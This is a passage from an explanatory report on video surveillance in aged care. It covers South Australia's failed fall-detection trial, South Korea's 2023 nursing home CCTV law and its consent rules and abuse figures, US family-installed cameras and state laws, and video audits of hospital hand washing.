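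But these patients fell about once every four days. Among residents who fell as often as those in Lancashire did before the alerts began, the same software would probably detect far fewer falls but raise just as many false alerts, so only about 15% of its alerts would be true. A home therefore can't expect the share of true alerts in one group of residents to hold for another.

### The argument over cameras

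Critics had objected before the trial began. Australian Aging Agenda's *Camera-centred care* (2019), an article listed by Flinders University, argued that good care is centred on the person, not the camera, and that the government had thrown out "ethics and evidence-based policy" by funding the trial. The complaint about evidence is somewhat odd, because a trial is a way to get evidence. In *The Use of Surveillance and Monitoring Technology in Aged Care* (2022), written for the older people's organisation COTA SA, Slater says the organisation supported the trial when some people wanted cameras everywhere without a trial. A stronger objection would be that the trial was prompted by abuse but wasn't designed to measure it.

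After the trial, Dementia Australia declined to endorse broad use of cameras but accepted that they might be appropriate in particular cases, with consent and safeguards. Its submission says the trial suggests that video surveillance may disrupt care and so reduce its overall quality. The disruption is well documented, but PwC found no evidence that the cameras improved or worsened the quality of care, so the claim about quality goes too far. Dementia Australia's *Video surveillance in residential aged care* (2022) instead recommends person-centred care, staff education and better-designed buildings, and says these have been shown to prevent serious incidents. They may well do so, but neither document cites a study showing this, and Dementia Australia expects stronger evidence for cameras.

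Supporters mostly blamed the way the trial was run. Pangallo called it an "unmitigated disaster" and said the state had wasted its money on an unproven system. He has a point, because the failure of an automatic fall detector is weak evidence about whether cameras work when independent people review the footage. But paying people to watch enough of that footage is difficult.

Penny Pratt, the opposition's spokesperson on ageing, argued that some patients were "over attended to", which was better than doing nothing. That may have been true for a lonely resident who enjoyed the visits, but they took staff time away from other residents, one of whom may have waited longer for medication. The federal health department said that the false alerts had put nobody in danger, which is hard to reconcile with a fall that staff left unanswered after months of false alerts.

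COTA SA's position is the most useful for anyone planning another trial. The organisation holds that residents should be free to choose cameras in their own rooms, as they could at home, and to refuse them at any time. It also asks what margin of error is acceptable and whether recording abuse deters it. SA Health had answered the question about error in advance by setting a limit of 10 false alerts a day, but it let the trial continue at three times that number.

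The state then consulted the public. Aged Care Guide's *How staff and families differ on CCTV in aged care facilities* reports that there was strong support for legislation on surveillance and that over half of those who gave a view preferred wearable devices to cameras. A wearable would avoid filming residents in their bedrooms. Dementia Australia points out that people with advanced dementia are often washed and helped with the toilet there.

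False alerts made that intrusion worse, which the debate largely overlooked. The 12,000 false alerts could have left up to 1,300 hours of footage in storage for seven years, at six and a half minutes per clip. Staff kneel when helping residents, so many of the bedroom clips probably show intimate care in which nothing went wrong.

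## South Korea's law requiring cameras in nursing homes

South Korea has required cameras in nursing homes nationwide since 22 June 2023, whereas South Australia used them in two homes and switched them off after a year. The Korean law doesn't require anyone to monitor the cameras. It mainly preserves evidence that families and investigators can ask to see, so its effect on neglect probably depends on how often they ask and whether staff expect them to.

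### Which rooms, and for how long

The camera requirement covers nursing homes and smaller group homes in the national long-term care insurance system, according to the Ministry of Health and Welfare's Q&A for home operators, *장기요양기관 CCTV 설치·운영 관련 Q&A* (2023). Each home needs at least one camera in every bedroom and shared living room, the corridor between them, the entrance, the dining room, the activity and therapy rooms, and any lift the home runs itself. Filming in bathrooms, toilets or changing rooms is a criminal offence.

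Cameras in bedrooms and living rooms must record around the clock, and homes may not set them to record only when something moves. This helps detect neglect because continuous footage can show that nobody came in. Motion-triggered cameras, like those at Muckamore, leave a gap in the recording when nobody comes in, but a fault could also cause a gap.

Sound recording is punishable by up to three years in prison or a fine of 30 million won, so the cameras can't capture an insult or the words of a resident calling from bed. A robot's conversation log would capture such speech but miss most of what the cameras show.

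Homes must keep footage for at least 60 days and delete it before it is 90 days old. If someone asks to see a recording within the 60 days, the home must keep it until the matter is settled. A home that lets the system overwrite it faces a fine of up to 1.5 million won, a little over US$1,000. The retention period should be long enough to look into a bruise that a relative notices on a visit. It is less suitable for slow neglect, because by the time a family realises that a resident has been losing weight for four months, the footage of the first missed meals is gone.

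### Bedrooms and the single refusal

Every bedroom must have a camera, but a home may film there only if all the residents of that room, or their guardians, agree. Otherwise staff unplug the cable to the recorder. In one of the ministry's examples, a home can't film in a four-bed room because only three of the four residents agree.

This makes filming much rarer than consent. If each resident's side agrees with probability p, and the decisions are independent, then

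P(a room with n residents can be filmed) = pⁿ

| Share who agree | One bed | Two beds | Four beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 81% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 66% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 41% |
| 60% | 60% | 36% | 13% |

Families in one home hear the same explanation from the same manager, so their decisions are probably more correlated than this estimate assumes, which would make the true share of filmed rooms higher. Even so, a home could persuade four in five families and still leave most of its four-bed rooms unfilmed. Most of the abuse in the Japanese figures happened in bedrooms.

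A home also needs the agreement of every resident or their guardian to go without cameras, and it has to ask them again each year. If each has a 95% chance of agreeing, a home with nine residents has a 63% chance of getting everyone's agreement, while a home with forty has a 13% chance. Homes without cameras are therefore likely to be small, which matters when comparing them with homes that have cameras.

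The ministry's longer guideline, *장기요양기관 영상정보처리기기 설치·운영 가이드라인* (2023), forbids homes to move residents or press them to leave because of their decision about bedroom filming. Residents can change their minds at any time. They decide for themselves unless cognitive decline prevents it, in which case a guardian decides. Guardians can be relatives as distant as cousins, and in a dispute the one who signed the care contract takes priority, which is simple to administer but doesn't settle whether proxy consent is ethical.

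### Who may look

A guardian who wants to check that a resident is safe can ask to see the footage. The home has ten days to reply and another seven to show it, but must show it immediately if a doctor's note describes signs of abuse. Officials and the regional elder protection agencies, which investigate abuse, also get immediate access.

A home may refuse to show footage to relatives who make indiscriminate requests because they are unhappy with the service, or who only want to see how someone is doing. These exceptions protect staff from harassment, but neglect often looks like poor service. A daughter who complains that her mother is always thirsty might not see any footage until her mother is ill enough to get a doctor's note.

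Care workers who suspect a colleague can't view the footage unless they are the resident's guardian, but they can report their suspicion to an agency that can view it. This extra step could matter, because much of Japan's reporting comes from staff.

The ministry says the cameras are not meant for constant monitoring. A home may assign someone to watch the screens at night in case of accidents, and it may install software that sends automatic alerts, but it may not use the cameras to monitor staff at work. A manager who used footage to check whether staff were turning residents on time, and then discussed it with them, would come close to breaking that rule. The law is therefore designed to provide evidence and allows live alerts, but it leaves little room for using footage to give staff feedback.

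The law's weak point as a deterrent is that almost all review of footage depends on someone suspecting harm and asking to see it. Homes must log every viewing and keep the log for three years, so the ministry could count the entries and publish how often anyone watches the footage. Care workers' actual chance of being seen, which can now only be guessed, would then be known.

The outcome after someone views the footage is also uncertain. *노인복지시설 내 학대 사건과 관련한 행정처분에 대한 취소소송 판례연구* (2025) examined 18 court rulings from 2020 to mid-2024 on sanctions against homes whose staff had abused residents. It identified two problems, insufficient evidence from the authorities and vague rules on sanctions. Footage should help with the evidence, but the rules would still be vague.

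The law's definition of a home also excludes long-term care hospitals. Edaily's *"성범죄자에 표창장 준 꼴"…노인학대 병원에 혈세 40억 '펑펑'* (2026) reports that 62 such hospitals with findings of abuse had received about 4 billion won in government payments for good-quality care. One in Chuncheon received about 200 million won despite more than 20 findings in a single year. Hospitals that can receive these payments despite repeated findings have little financial reason to avoid another, whether or not they have cameras.

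### What managers, workers and relatives thought

Shortly before the law took effect, Kim, Kwon and colleagues surveyed 743 managers, 802 care workers and 864 relatives (*Comparison of stakeholder's perceptions of mandatory CCTV installation in long-term care facilities*, 2023). Among those surveyed, 96.5% of relatives, 83.2% of care workers and 65.0% of managers supported mandatory cameras.

Surprisingly, the workers were more supportive than their managers, even though the cameras would film them all day. Perhaps they hoped that footage would clear them of false accusations, while managers thought about the cost and liability. Someone can support a national law without agreeing to a camera over their mother's bed, so the 96.5% doesn't estimate consent to cameras in bedrooms. The survey also didn't include residents.

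### Abuse counts before and after the law

Confirmed abuse in care facilities was rising long before cameras became compulsory. KIHASA, South Korea's institute for health and social affairs, counted 71 cases in 2009 and 617 in 2019. The table continues with the ministry's annual figures, taken from Asia Economy's *Today is 'Elder Abuse Prevention Day'* (2021) and *Increase in Elder Abuse Due to Prolonged COVID-19* (2022), Nam's *Elder abuse cases steadily rising* (2024), and Herald Business (2026). Dashes mark figures missing from these sources, and "about" marks figures calculated from percentages.

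| Year | Reports, all settings | Confirmed, all settings | Residential facilities | Day facilities | Facilities together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 16,071 | 5,243 | – | – | 617 |
| 2020 | 16,973 | 6,259 | about 520 | – | – |
| 2021 | 19,391 | 6,774 | 536 | 87 | 623 |
| 2022 | 19,552 | – | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 21,936 | about 7,000 | – | – | – |
| 2024 | about 22,800 | about 7,170 | – | – | 647 |
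| 2025 | 26,578 | 7,973 | 614 | 87 | 701 |

These totals do not separate neglect from other abuse in facilities. Neglect made up 7.8% of abuse across all settings in 2020, but 88% of that year's cases happened in private homes, so the 7.8% figure is a poor guide to nursing homes.

The 2025 total of 701 was 54 higher than the year before, a rise of 8.3%. This doesn't show that the cameras failed, because a small increase in the share of abuse that comes to light could account for the whole rise. For example, if 10% of abuse came to light in 2024 and 11% in 2025, actual abuse fell slightly. An increase of that size in the share detected in nursing homes is plausible. Reports across all settings rose by 16.8% in 2025, and the ministry attributed part of that rise to easier reporting, including through a phone app.

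Chance could also explain the difference. If cases occurred independently and the risk had not changed, two yearly totals of this size would differ by 54 or more about one time in seven. Cases actually come in clusters, as at the hospital in Chuncheon, so large differences are even more common.

Comparisons with other settings don't show clearly whether the cameras reduced abuse. Between 2021 and 2025, confirmed cases rose by 14.6% in residential facilities and by 18.7% in private homes, which suggests that the cameras may have helped a little. In day facilities, which the law doesn't cover, the count was 87 in both years, which suggests the reverse. Both comparisons are weak. In 2021 the pandemic kept many relatives from visiting nursing homes, so more abuse there may have gone unnoticed. The ministry has also been monitoring private households at high risk of repeated abuse, partly with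 AI counsellors and remote devices. None of the counts is adjusted for changes in the number of people in care.

The figures for 2026 will be even harder to interpret. From this year, a facility with a finding of abuse drops one level in its official rating and loses its eligibility for bonus payments. That gives homes more reason both to prevent abuse and to avoid reporting it, and either would lower the count.

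### The earlier mandate for daycare

South Korea had already used cameras to protect small children, who also have trouble reporting what happens to them. After an abuse case at a daycare centre in Incheon, the government required a camera in each room of more than 40,000 centres. The rule took effect on 19 September 2015, with fines of up to 3 million won starting that December, according to *Daycare center with no cameras to be fined* (Kim, 2015).

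Kang reports in *Despite CCTV, Repeated Childcare Center Abuse... What Is the Problem?* that recorded abuse in daycare centres then more than tripled, from 432 cases in 2015 to 1,371 in 2019. Better detection is a less plausible explanation here than in nursing homes, because there is a much larger increase to explain. If 10% of abuse came to light in 2015, the share would have had to exceed about 32% by 2019 for actual abuse to have fallen. That is possible, since parents gained a right to watch the footage. Gong Hyejeong, who heads a child abuse prevention association, attributes the rise to people now reporting behaviour they would once have accepted.

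One case Kang describes followed the same course as Muckamore. A child at a centre in Seoul told a parent about being hit by the teacher. The parent watched the footage, and police came to suspect the teacher of habitually hitting and force-feeding 14 children aged two and three. The camera provided evidence only after a child reported being hit, which many people with advanced dementia could not have done.

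A daycare teacher told Kang that people rarely stay conscious of a camera that is always there. That fits the case in Seoul, but cases that come to light are a biased sample because they leave out teachers who remembered the camera and held back.

The drawbacks for teachers are somewhat better documented. Asia Economy's *Mandatory Installation for 10 Years... Childcare Teachers' Concerns Over 'Show CCTV First'* describes a survey in which teachers rated statements out of 5. Teachers at centres with cameras rated the statement that cameras restrict educational activities at 3.54, compared with 3.29 among teachers at centres without them. They rated support for the mandate at 2.74 and a preference for working without cameras at 3.37. The gap between the two groups is small, and teachers who dislike cameras may have looked for jobs without them. If so, the survey understates how much cameras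 bother teachers in general.

The individual accounts are more worrying. One teacher described a parent who demanded footage without giving a reason and brought the police, then apologised after watching it. Her centre had also told her not to touch children's heads, in case it looked like abuse. Another teacher was afraid to hold a child's arm while talking to them about their behaviour. Dementia care staff have to touch residents to wash and turn them, but holding a frightened resident's hand is optional. If care workers stopped holding hands because of how it might look on screen, residents would lose some of their care and the abuse figures would not change.

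Cameras also fail. Asia Economy's *Parents of Chuncheon Child Abuse Victim Appeal* reports that parents who alleged that a teacher had kicked their children in the stomach tried to check the footage and learned that the classroom camera had not been working. The school was a public kindergarten, where the law recommends cameras but does not require them. The parents petitioned for mandatory cameras with regular checks, and for sound recordings that people could listen to only in a dispute. The rules for nursing homes require weekly camera checks but would forbid such sound recordings.

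### How to find out whether the law works

South Korea has much of what a proper evaluation needs. Since November 2023, homes have registered their cameras by type of room and recorded any opt-out, according to *장기요양기관 CCTV 등록 관련 전산 매뉴얼* (2024), a manual for the online system. The older version of the register listed cameras in bedrooms, corridors and entrances. If the old entries survive, researchers could identify which homes had cameras before the law and which installed them because of it.

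The early adopters would show what was changing anyway:

estimated effect = change in late-adopting homes − change in early-adopting homes

Suppose pressure sores fell from 8 to 6 per 100 residents in the late adopters and from 7 to 6.5 in the early ones. The estimate would be −2 − (−0.5), or 1.5 fewer sores per 100 residents. This estimate is valid only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which researchers could check by comparing their trends before 2023. Hospital admissions for dehydration would also suit this test, since cameras don't help anyone discover them.

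Bedroom consent allows a finer comparison between two residents of the same home whose families both agreed to filming. One is on camera because the three people sharing the room also agreed, while the other is not because a roommate refused. This comparison largely avoids the usual worry that families who want cameras differ from those who don't. Homes don't report bedroom consent to the local authority, so researchers would have to collect the forms from the homes themselves and ask whether staff knew which cameras were unplugged. If staff didn't know, the unplugged cameras could deter neglect just as well, and the comparison would show no difference even if working cameras deter neglect.

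Day centres allow another comparison because the law doesn't cover them. Before the camera requirement began, the city of Ulsan decided to pay for cameras in 50 of its 116 day and night care centres, according to Asia Economy's *Ulsan City Supports Installation of CCTV to Prevent Elder Abuse*. The other 66 could serve as a control group, though the centres that got the money may already have been better run. Choosing the centres by lottery would have avoided this problem at almost no cost. England is planning a pilot of CCTV in nurseries and could still use a lottery to decide which nurseries get cameras first.

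## Cameras placed by families in American nursing homes

South Korean nursing homes run their own cameras, and relatives have to ask to see the footage. In the United States, families often buy a camera themselves, put it in the resident's room and watch the video on a phone. Some of these cameras have recorded serious abuse and neglect and helped send workers to prison. But in the best-known cases, the family hid the camera after something had gone wrong. These cases show that cameras can detect bad care, but they provide little evidence about whether cameras deter it.

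### Three hidden cameras

Eryetha Mayberry, who was 96 and had dementia, lived at the Quail Creek nursing home in Oklahoma City. Her daughters suspected that someone was stealing her belongings, so they hid a motion-activated camera in her room. In April 2012 it recorded one aide slapping her in the face while another watched (Insurance Journal, 2015). ABA Journal's *'Granny cam' law aimed at curbing nursing-home abuse takes effect in Oklahoma* adds that an aide stuffed latex gloves into her mouth and that the two workers flung her onto the bed. Mayberry could not remember what had happened (News On 6, 2012), so her family might never have learned of the abuse if they had not suspected theft.

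The home fired both aides. One pleaded guilty to abuse and neglect by a caretaker and was sentenced to seven years, with all but the first two suspended, according to News 9 (2012). In 2015 a jury awarded the daughters $1.2 million in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages. Associated Press' *$1.6 million judgment in nursing home abuse* (2016) reports that a federal jury found that the home's former owner had fraudulently moved money out of its accounts to avoid paying this judgment and an earlier one. The jury ordered him to pay almost $1.6 million from his own funds. Large verdicts are a weaker threat to nursing homes if owners think they can move the money out first. Oklahoma also passed a law allowing cameras in residents' rooms.

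Esther Piskor, who was 78 and had Alzheimer's disease, depended on the staff of a MetroHealth nursing home in Cleveland, Ohio, for all her needs. Her son Steve complained to the home four times after noticing marks on her face and finding her sitting in her own faeces, according to *Ohio nursing home worker pleads guilty to abuse*, a law firm's summary of local press reports. When nothing changed, he installed a visible camera. Administrators told staff they could cover the lens with a towel while caring for her. In 2011 he hid another camera in an air purifier.

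The Ohio Attorney General's *State Tested Nursing Assistant Virgen Caraballo Pleads Guilty to Patient Abuse* (2011) describes videos of an aide forcing Esther Piskor from her bed to a wheelchair, tossing her onto the bed and pushing her face into it while washing her. Her son, Steve Piskor, also saw aides neglect her for long periods, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *Ohio law allowing cameras in nursing home rooms to prevent abuse*. News 5 Cleveland's *Family fights to keep woman's abuser locked up* reports that the aide admitted seven counts of patient abuse and was sentenced to ten and a half years in prison, but won early release in 2019. A second aide went to jail, and the home was fined $357,000, according to AARP's *Added Protection*. Steve Piskor then campaigned for a decade for what became Esther's Law, which has given Ohio's nursing home residents a right to cameras since March 2022.

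The third case is from 2026. Albert O'Toole, a Gulf War veteran with a brain injury and Alzheimer's disease, lived in the state-run veterans' home at Montrose, New York. His wife, Angela Sangro, visited every night. She noticed unexplained bruises and thought he seemed agitated and heavily medicated, so she secretly put a camera in his room. In the video, his longtime aide yanks food from his hands, appears to hit him on the head with a broom and forces him into a restraint chair. O'Toole cries out, and nobody comes to check on him (Rosenblum and Danuff, 2026, *Hidden camera catches alleged abuse at state-run veterans home*).

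Prosecutors charged the aide with a felony, and the state home fired him. He kept a second job on the same campus with the federal Department of Veterans Affairs, which began removing him only after the broadcast, Rosenblum reported in *Turn To Tara investigation into alleged abuse at NY veterans home* (2026). On 2 October he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received a year of interim probation. The district attorney, Susan Cacace, said in News 12's *'It makes you cringe.' DA demands stronger patient protections* (2026) that the video had missed part of the incident and that her office didn't think it could prove every element of the felony. She also said she would "probably not" have charged him at all without the camera.

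The home promised retraining, more oversight and daily skin checks, according to *New safeguards announced at veterans home following Turn To Tara investigation* (Rosenblum and Danuff, 2026). Skin checks are a sensible response to bruises that nobody followed up and could also catch early pressure sores, but they would not show that a resident had gone all afternoon without a drink.

### Better at detection than deterrence

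In the deterrence chain from the first section, a hidden camera reduces the chance that the worker knows about it to roughly zero, but makes it much more likely that someone reviews the footage. A relative has only one room to watch, knows the resident well and already suspects a problem. According to the law firm's summary, Steve Piskor had footage of abuse within two days. At Muckamore, nobody watched the maintained camera system for two years.

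Family cameras are unusually good at detecting neglect because relatives can recognise signs that a stranger might not. KFF Health News' *Why Cameras Are Popping Up in Eldercare Facilities* describes Jackie Hourigan, who had memory problems and lived in an assisted living facility in Minnesota. Her weight fell to 94 pounds (43 kg), and her children often found her still in bed at mid-morning in soaked clothes. They put a camera on top of her refrigerator and saw her go hours without a change of clothes. They also saw an aide wake her for breakfast and then leave. On its own, that clip would look like a polite aide doing her job, but Hourigan's daughters knew she couldn't open the heavy door to get to the dining room.

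Ohio's attorney general used the same method on a larger scale, putting cameras in nursing homes with the families' permission. ABA Journal reports that the cameras recorded an aide who repeatedly left food beside a stroke patient who couldn't eat without help. Distinguishing this kind of neglect from a single lapse takes footage of several meals, which is a good reason to keep recording after the first suspicious incident.

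The footage matters partly because paper records can be false. In 2013 staff at the Montrose home found an 84-year-old resident with dementia and Parkinson's disease on the floor of his room early one morning, and he died shortly afterwards. The New York Attorney General accused two employees of failing to check on him properly overnight and of recording that they had (*A.G. Schneiderman Announces Arrest Of Westchester Nurse And Nurse Aide*, 2014). Investigators could have checked those records in minutes against footage from a camera facing the door.

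The burden of watching falls on the family. Sangro told the reporters that she could no longer sleep and watched her husband on the camera at night to make sure nobody was hurting him.

These cases can't show how often cameras record mistreatment, because footage of decent care doesn't make the news. They also come from families who already had grounds for suspicion. Cameras in a home with no complaints would presumably record far less mistreatment.

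There is a little evidence about workers who had been warned. According to two law firms' accounts, the summary of press reports and another by Slater & Zurz, Steve Piskor put up a sign about the hidden camera, which recorded abuse anyway. In Cincinnati, a son told WCPO, a local television station, that he had posted two signs and notified staff on the day he installed a camera, which later recorded an alleged assault on his mother. So a warning doesn't deter everyone. Perhaps some staff never read the signs, or assumed that no one would watch. But, as with the South Korean daycare cases, there would be nothing to report about workers who behaved better because of a sign.

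Staff can also interfere with a camera they know about. A Minnesota family found that employees kept turning their webcam away from the bed or unplugging it, according to The Conversation's *Webcams in nursing home rooms may deter elder abuse*. The daughter bolted it to the furniture and complained to the state health department, which ruled in 2017 that the home had to allow the camera.

### From hidden cameras to state laws

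Texas passed the first state law allowing cameras in nursing home rooms in 2001. Levy, Kilgour and Berridge, who studied these laws, say the cameras are meant to detect and deter both abuse and neglect. KFF Health News listed 18 states with such laws in 2025, half of them added since 2020. It suggests the number grew because the pandemic locked families out of facilities for months and because people had become used to cameras and video calls. The Florida House of Representatives' *Electronic Monitoring Devices in Long-term Care Facilities* (2025), a staff analysis of a bill, counted 19 states, 17 of which also covered assisted living.

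Illinois is a recent example of camera rights spreading to assisted living, where residents typically need less nursing. Nursing home residents there have had a right to cameras since 2016, and a law signed on 26 June 2026 gives the same right to another 28,600 people in assisted living and shared housing, according to Whig's *New Illinois law expands optional camera use in assisted living facilities* (2026). The camera is optional and must be visible, with a sign outside the door to warn anyone entering. Residents pay for it, and any roommate must consent.

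Rules about notifying the facility largely determine whether a camera can deter mistreatment or only gather candid evidence of it. Minnesota's compromise looks sensible. According to *Which States Allow Cameras in Nursing Homes*, a guide to the laws by the vendor Credenza Health, residents there normally have to notify the facility, but they can record for up to 14 days first if they fear retaliation or suspect mistreatment.

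Cost is a smaller obstacle than it was: a webcam in Minnesota that staff kept unplugging cost $199. But a resident with no relatives is unlikely to have anyone to install a camera, monitor it, or visit and notice bruises. New Jersey and Wisconsin lend cameras to worried families, who still have to monitor them themselves.

Fear of retaliation is one reason families hide cameras. Hourigan's daughters worried that the facility would evict her if it found their camera. After the abuse of Esther Piskor came out, MetroHealth arranged to move her to another home, which it said was for her safety. *State Regulators Cite MetroHealth for Lack of Policies Protecting Patients From Abuse*, published by Becker's ASC, reports that her son called the move retaliation. Esther's Law now forbids homes to retaliate against residents who want a camera. The Florida bill would have let regulators fine a facility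 $500 for each violation, a weak deterrent for a company that could lose a million-dollar lawsuit over the footage. The bill set a heavier penalty for tampering, with up to a year in prison or a $1,000 fine.

Legal rights may have little effect on whether families use cameras. Several relatives told KFF Health News that administrators had said cameras weren't allowed but never raised the subject again, and the cameras stayed in place.

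These laws mostly leave the footage with the family. In Ohio, only residents, their representatives, the police and anyone the resident permits may watch it. Illinois's long-term care ombudsman said the cameras there are not for facility staff to use. This protects privacy, but managers can learn from the footage only if the family chooses to share it.

New York is not on KFF Health News' list of states with comparable laws. After the Montrose case, Cacace said she would push for a law requiring cameras in all facilities that care for vulnerable children and adults, and in bedrooms when guardians ask for them. She also set up a task force with state lawmakers. Her plan is closer to South Korea's law than to Esther's Law, because it would make cameras compulsory. If the facilities also run the cameras, New York will have to decide who watches the footage, a problem that mostly doesn't arise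 with cameras placed by families.

Trade groups have resisted even the optional version. In Arizona, camera bills passed the state House two years in a row and then failed in the Senate. Their sponsor blamed industry opposition and introduced another bill, *electronic monitoring; health care facilities*, in 2026.

### What managers expected

The main survey of American facilities, *Cameras on beds* (Berridge, Halpern and Levy, 2019), shows some of the reasons for resistance. It received 273 anonymous responses in 2016 from nursing homes and assisted living facilities in 39 states and Washington, D.C. The researchers recruited through the newsletters of two linked trade associations, whose readers are mainly administrators and executive directors, so the respondents were mostly managers, not the aides whom a bedroom camera would film all day.

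The number of respondents was little more than 1% of the newsletters' combined total of about 22,000 subscriptions. Berridge and colleagues warn that people with strong feelings or direct experience may have been more likely to answer. They used the survey to find the range of concerns, not to estimate how common each one is, and the counts below are best read with that purpose in mind.

| What respondents wrote about cameras in rooms | Mentions |
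|---|---|
| They would invade residents' privacy | 172 |
| They could deter abuse or settle allegations of abuse or theft | 111 |
| They would keep staff careful about good care | 52 |
| They would demoralise, stress or intimidate staff, or show a lack of confidence in them | 32 |
| Facilities could use them for care, such as watching for falls | 24 |

The second row combines deterrence with evidence, so it doesn't show how many managers believed in deterrence. Some didn't. One wrote that a camera's only possible advantage would be as a tool in an investigation. Another had investigated several allegations, most of which turned out to be unfounded, and thought a camera could provide the missing verification. Helping to disprove unfounded allegations would benefit workers, but the well-known cases leave this out.

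Respondents repeatedly raised the privacy of residents in bed, where staff wash them and change their underwear. One manager asked whether a resident would really want that recorded. Several respondents thought recording it would violate a resident's dignity even if dementia kept her from noticing the camera. Berridge and colleagues agree, and compare respecting her dignity to respecting the dead, who can't notice a violation either.

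They also suggest that a good aide acts partly as a trustee for the resident and does the right thing because the resident depends on her. Being filmed shows her that others don't trust her to do so, which could weaken the sense of responsibility that made supervision unnecessary. In The Conversation, one worker compared cameras to having a supervisor "breathing over your shoulder" and said that they "take away employees' confidence". Other respondents feared a culture of mistrust and damage to the relationships that good dementia care depends on.

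This could well happen, but the survey collected predictions and did not measure changes in trust or care. Managers may also be poor judges of what aides think. In the South Korean survey, care workers supported compulsory cameras more than managers did. American aides might feel differently, since a family that hides a camera, unlike a government that requires cameras nationwide, is accusing someone in particular.

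Only 18.7% of respondents knew of a camera in their facility, and most of these knew of one to three. Fewer than half of the 103 facilities that allowed cameras or had one required a sign or other notice that a camera was present. Most aides at the time therefore probably had little reason to think about cameras when they walked into a room.

### Care in front of a camera

Gloria Puurveen, a former nursing home music therapist, studied the ethics of filming nursing home residents with dementia as a doctoral student at the University of British Columbia. Pacific Standard's *The Limits of Camera Monitoring to Reduce Caregiver Abuse* reports her finding that being on camera for a short time can make care "less organic", though not necessarily worse.

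Puurveen's study is modest evidence that carers change their behaviour when they know about a camera, as they must if cameras are to deter neglect. It also suggests a drawback like the one that worried South Korean daycare teachers. An aide who usually sings while she helps a resident dress might stop because she feels silly on film. But the carers were filmed only temporarily, and the awkwardness and any deterrence might both fade with time.

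Puurveen also raised two possibilities for future research. Workers who dislike cameras might withdraw from certain duties, and some might give more attention to residents with cameras, perhaps without realising it. This extra attention would put residents whose families haven't bought a camera at a disadvantage.

### The missing comparison

Supporters often state as fact that cameras deter abuse. Minnesota's ombudsman told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that "the use of cameras can be a deterrent", and gave a plausible reason but no data. There seems to be no study comparing homes or states before and after one of these laws. Berridge and colleagues found virtually no research on whether cameras in residents' rooms prevent or detect abuse, and in 2025 Berridge told KFF Health News that there was "zero research cited to back up these bills".

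Because states adopted their laws at different times, researchers should be able to compare trends in pressure sores between states that had passed a law and states that hadn't yet done so. They would first have to establish when each law passed, because sources disagree. KFF Health News counts Utah among the states that acted after 2020, while Berridge and colleagues already included it in 2019.

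A bigger difficulty is that these laws only permit cameras. If neglect is equally common in all rooms and cameras affect only the rooms they are in, then

fall in neglect across a state = extra share of rooms with a camera × fall in neglect in each of those rooms

Suppose a law raises the share of rooms with cameras from 2% to 5%, and each camera cuts neglect in its room by a quarter. Neglect across the state would fall by 0.03 × 0.25, or 0.75%. No study of state averages would detect a drop that small, and researchers might wrongly conclude that cameras don't work.

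Researchers therefore need to know which rooms have cameras and when they were installed. Much of this information probably exists already, because laws such as Oklahoma's have residents file a consent form with the facility. If states collected the forms and linked them to health records, researchers could compare residents who got a camera with similar residents in homes where nobody had one. Comparing them with neighbours in the same home would be riskier, because staff could have shifted their attention to the filmed residents, as Puurveen suspected might happen. The cameras would then appear to reduce neglect even if the total hadn't changed.

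The 14 days for which Minnesota lets some families record before notifying the facility could provide the most direct test of deterrence. Some of these families will have footage of the same room from before and after the facility learned of the camera. With their permission, reviewers who didn't know whether the footage came from before or after notice could score how long the resident waited for help, whether she got her drinks and how roughly staff handled her. Care might improve after notice even without deterrence, because families tend to start recording when things are at their worst and may complain about what they see. Comparing only the last few days before notice with the first few days after it would reduce the effect of when families start recording, and leaving out families who had already complained would reduce the effect of complaints.

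## Video review that measured results in hospitals and dementia units

Nobody has measured whether the cameras American families install reduce neglect, but researchers have measured how video affects hand washing in intensive care and falls in dementia units. In some of these studies, the cameras ran for weeks before staff regularly saw results, which helps separate the effect of being recorded from the effect of learning what the recordings show.

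### Hand washing in intensive care

In *Using high-technology to enforce low-technology safety measures*, Armellino, Hussain and colleagues (2012) studied a 17-bed intensive care unit in New York state from June 2008 to June 2010. Cameras covered every sink and sanitiser dispenser, and doorway sensors recorded each entry and exit. Auditors at an outside company checked the video. Workers had 10 seconds from entering or leaving a patient's room to clean their hands, according to Relias Media's *Candid camera boosts HCW hand hygiene rates*.

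For the first 16 weeks, staff did not see the scores. After that, electronic boards in the hallway displayed them continuously, and supervisors received summaries by email.

| Period | Length | Checks | Passes | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording only | 16 weeks | 60,542 | 3,933 | 6.5% |
| Scores shown, first part | 16 weeks | 73,080 | 59,627 | 81.6% |
| Scores shown, second part | 75 weeks | 298,860 | 262,826 | 87.9% |

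Staff knew about the cameras from the start. Bruce Farber, the hospital's chief of infectious diseases and one of the researchers, told Relias Media that there were signs up. Auditors reviewed the footage, but at first nobody acted on what they found, and the pass rate was 6.5%. The rate before the cameras is unknown, but being recorded can't have raised it by more than 6.5 percentage points. Showing staff their scores then raised it by 75 points.

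The 6.5% rate is low partly because the standard was strict. Observers who made occasional checks in person, the usual method, had recorded much higher rates, but their presence probably inflated them. *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation* cites earlier studies in which staff cleaned their hands substantially more often when an auditor was there. The camera over the sink apparently did not have this effect. The paper advises auditors who want accurate figures to stay on a unit for no more than 10 to 20 minutes at a time.

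It is less clear why the scores worked. Farber thought that people need to know how they are doing before they change. He also told Today's Hospitalist, in *High tech handwashing*, that people change their behaviour when they are watched, and the article describes staff as competitive and keen to avoid public embarrassment. That second explanation is close to deterrence, with colleagues' opinion as the penalty. The boards and the emails to supervisors started together, so we can't tell from the study how much each contributed. The boards also praised whole shifts for good scores, which is gentler than using footage to discipline someone. Donna Armellino said in Relias Media's *Cameras + feedback = 88% HH compliance* that worries about being watched disappeared very quickly, though staff may not have complained to her because she ran the project.

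The study covered one unit and had no comparison unit. That would matter more if the change had been smaller, but it is hard to think of anything else that would take hand washing from 6.5% to over 80% within weeks. The gain lasted for 91 weeks, but the boards stayed on throughout, so the study didn't test whether the habit would survive without them. The result is for hand washing, so it doesn't show how many infections the hospital prevented.

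The door sensors made the reviewing manageable by marking the few seconds that auditors needed to watch. The auditors made about 580 checks a day. At 20 seconds each, that would take a little over three hours, less time than watching half a day of footage from one camera. Most of the auditors worked in India, and monitoring each additional unit cost about $1,000 a month. Even so, the cost had kept the hospital from extending the system beyond intensive care.

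### When inspectors arrive

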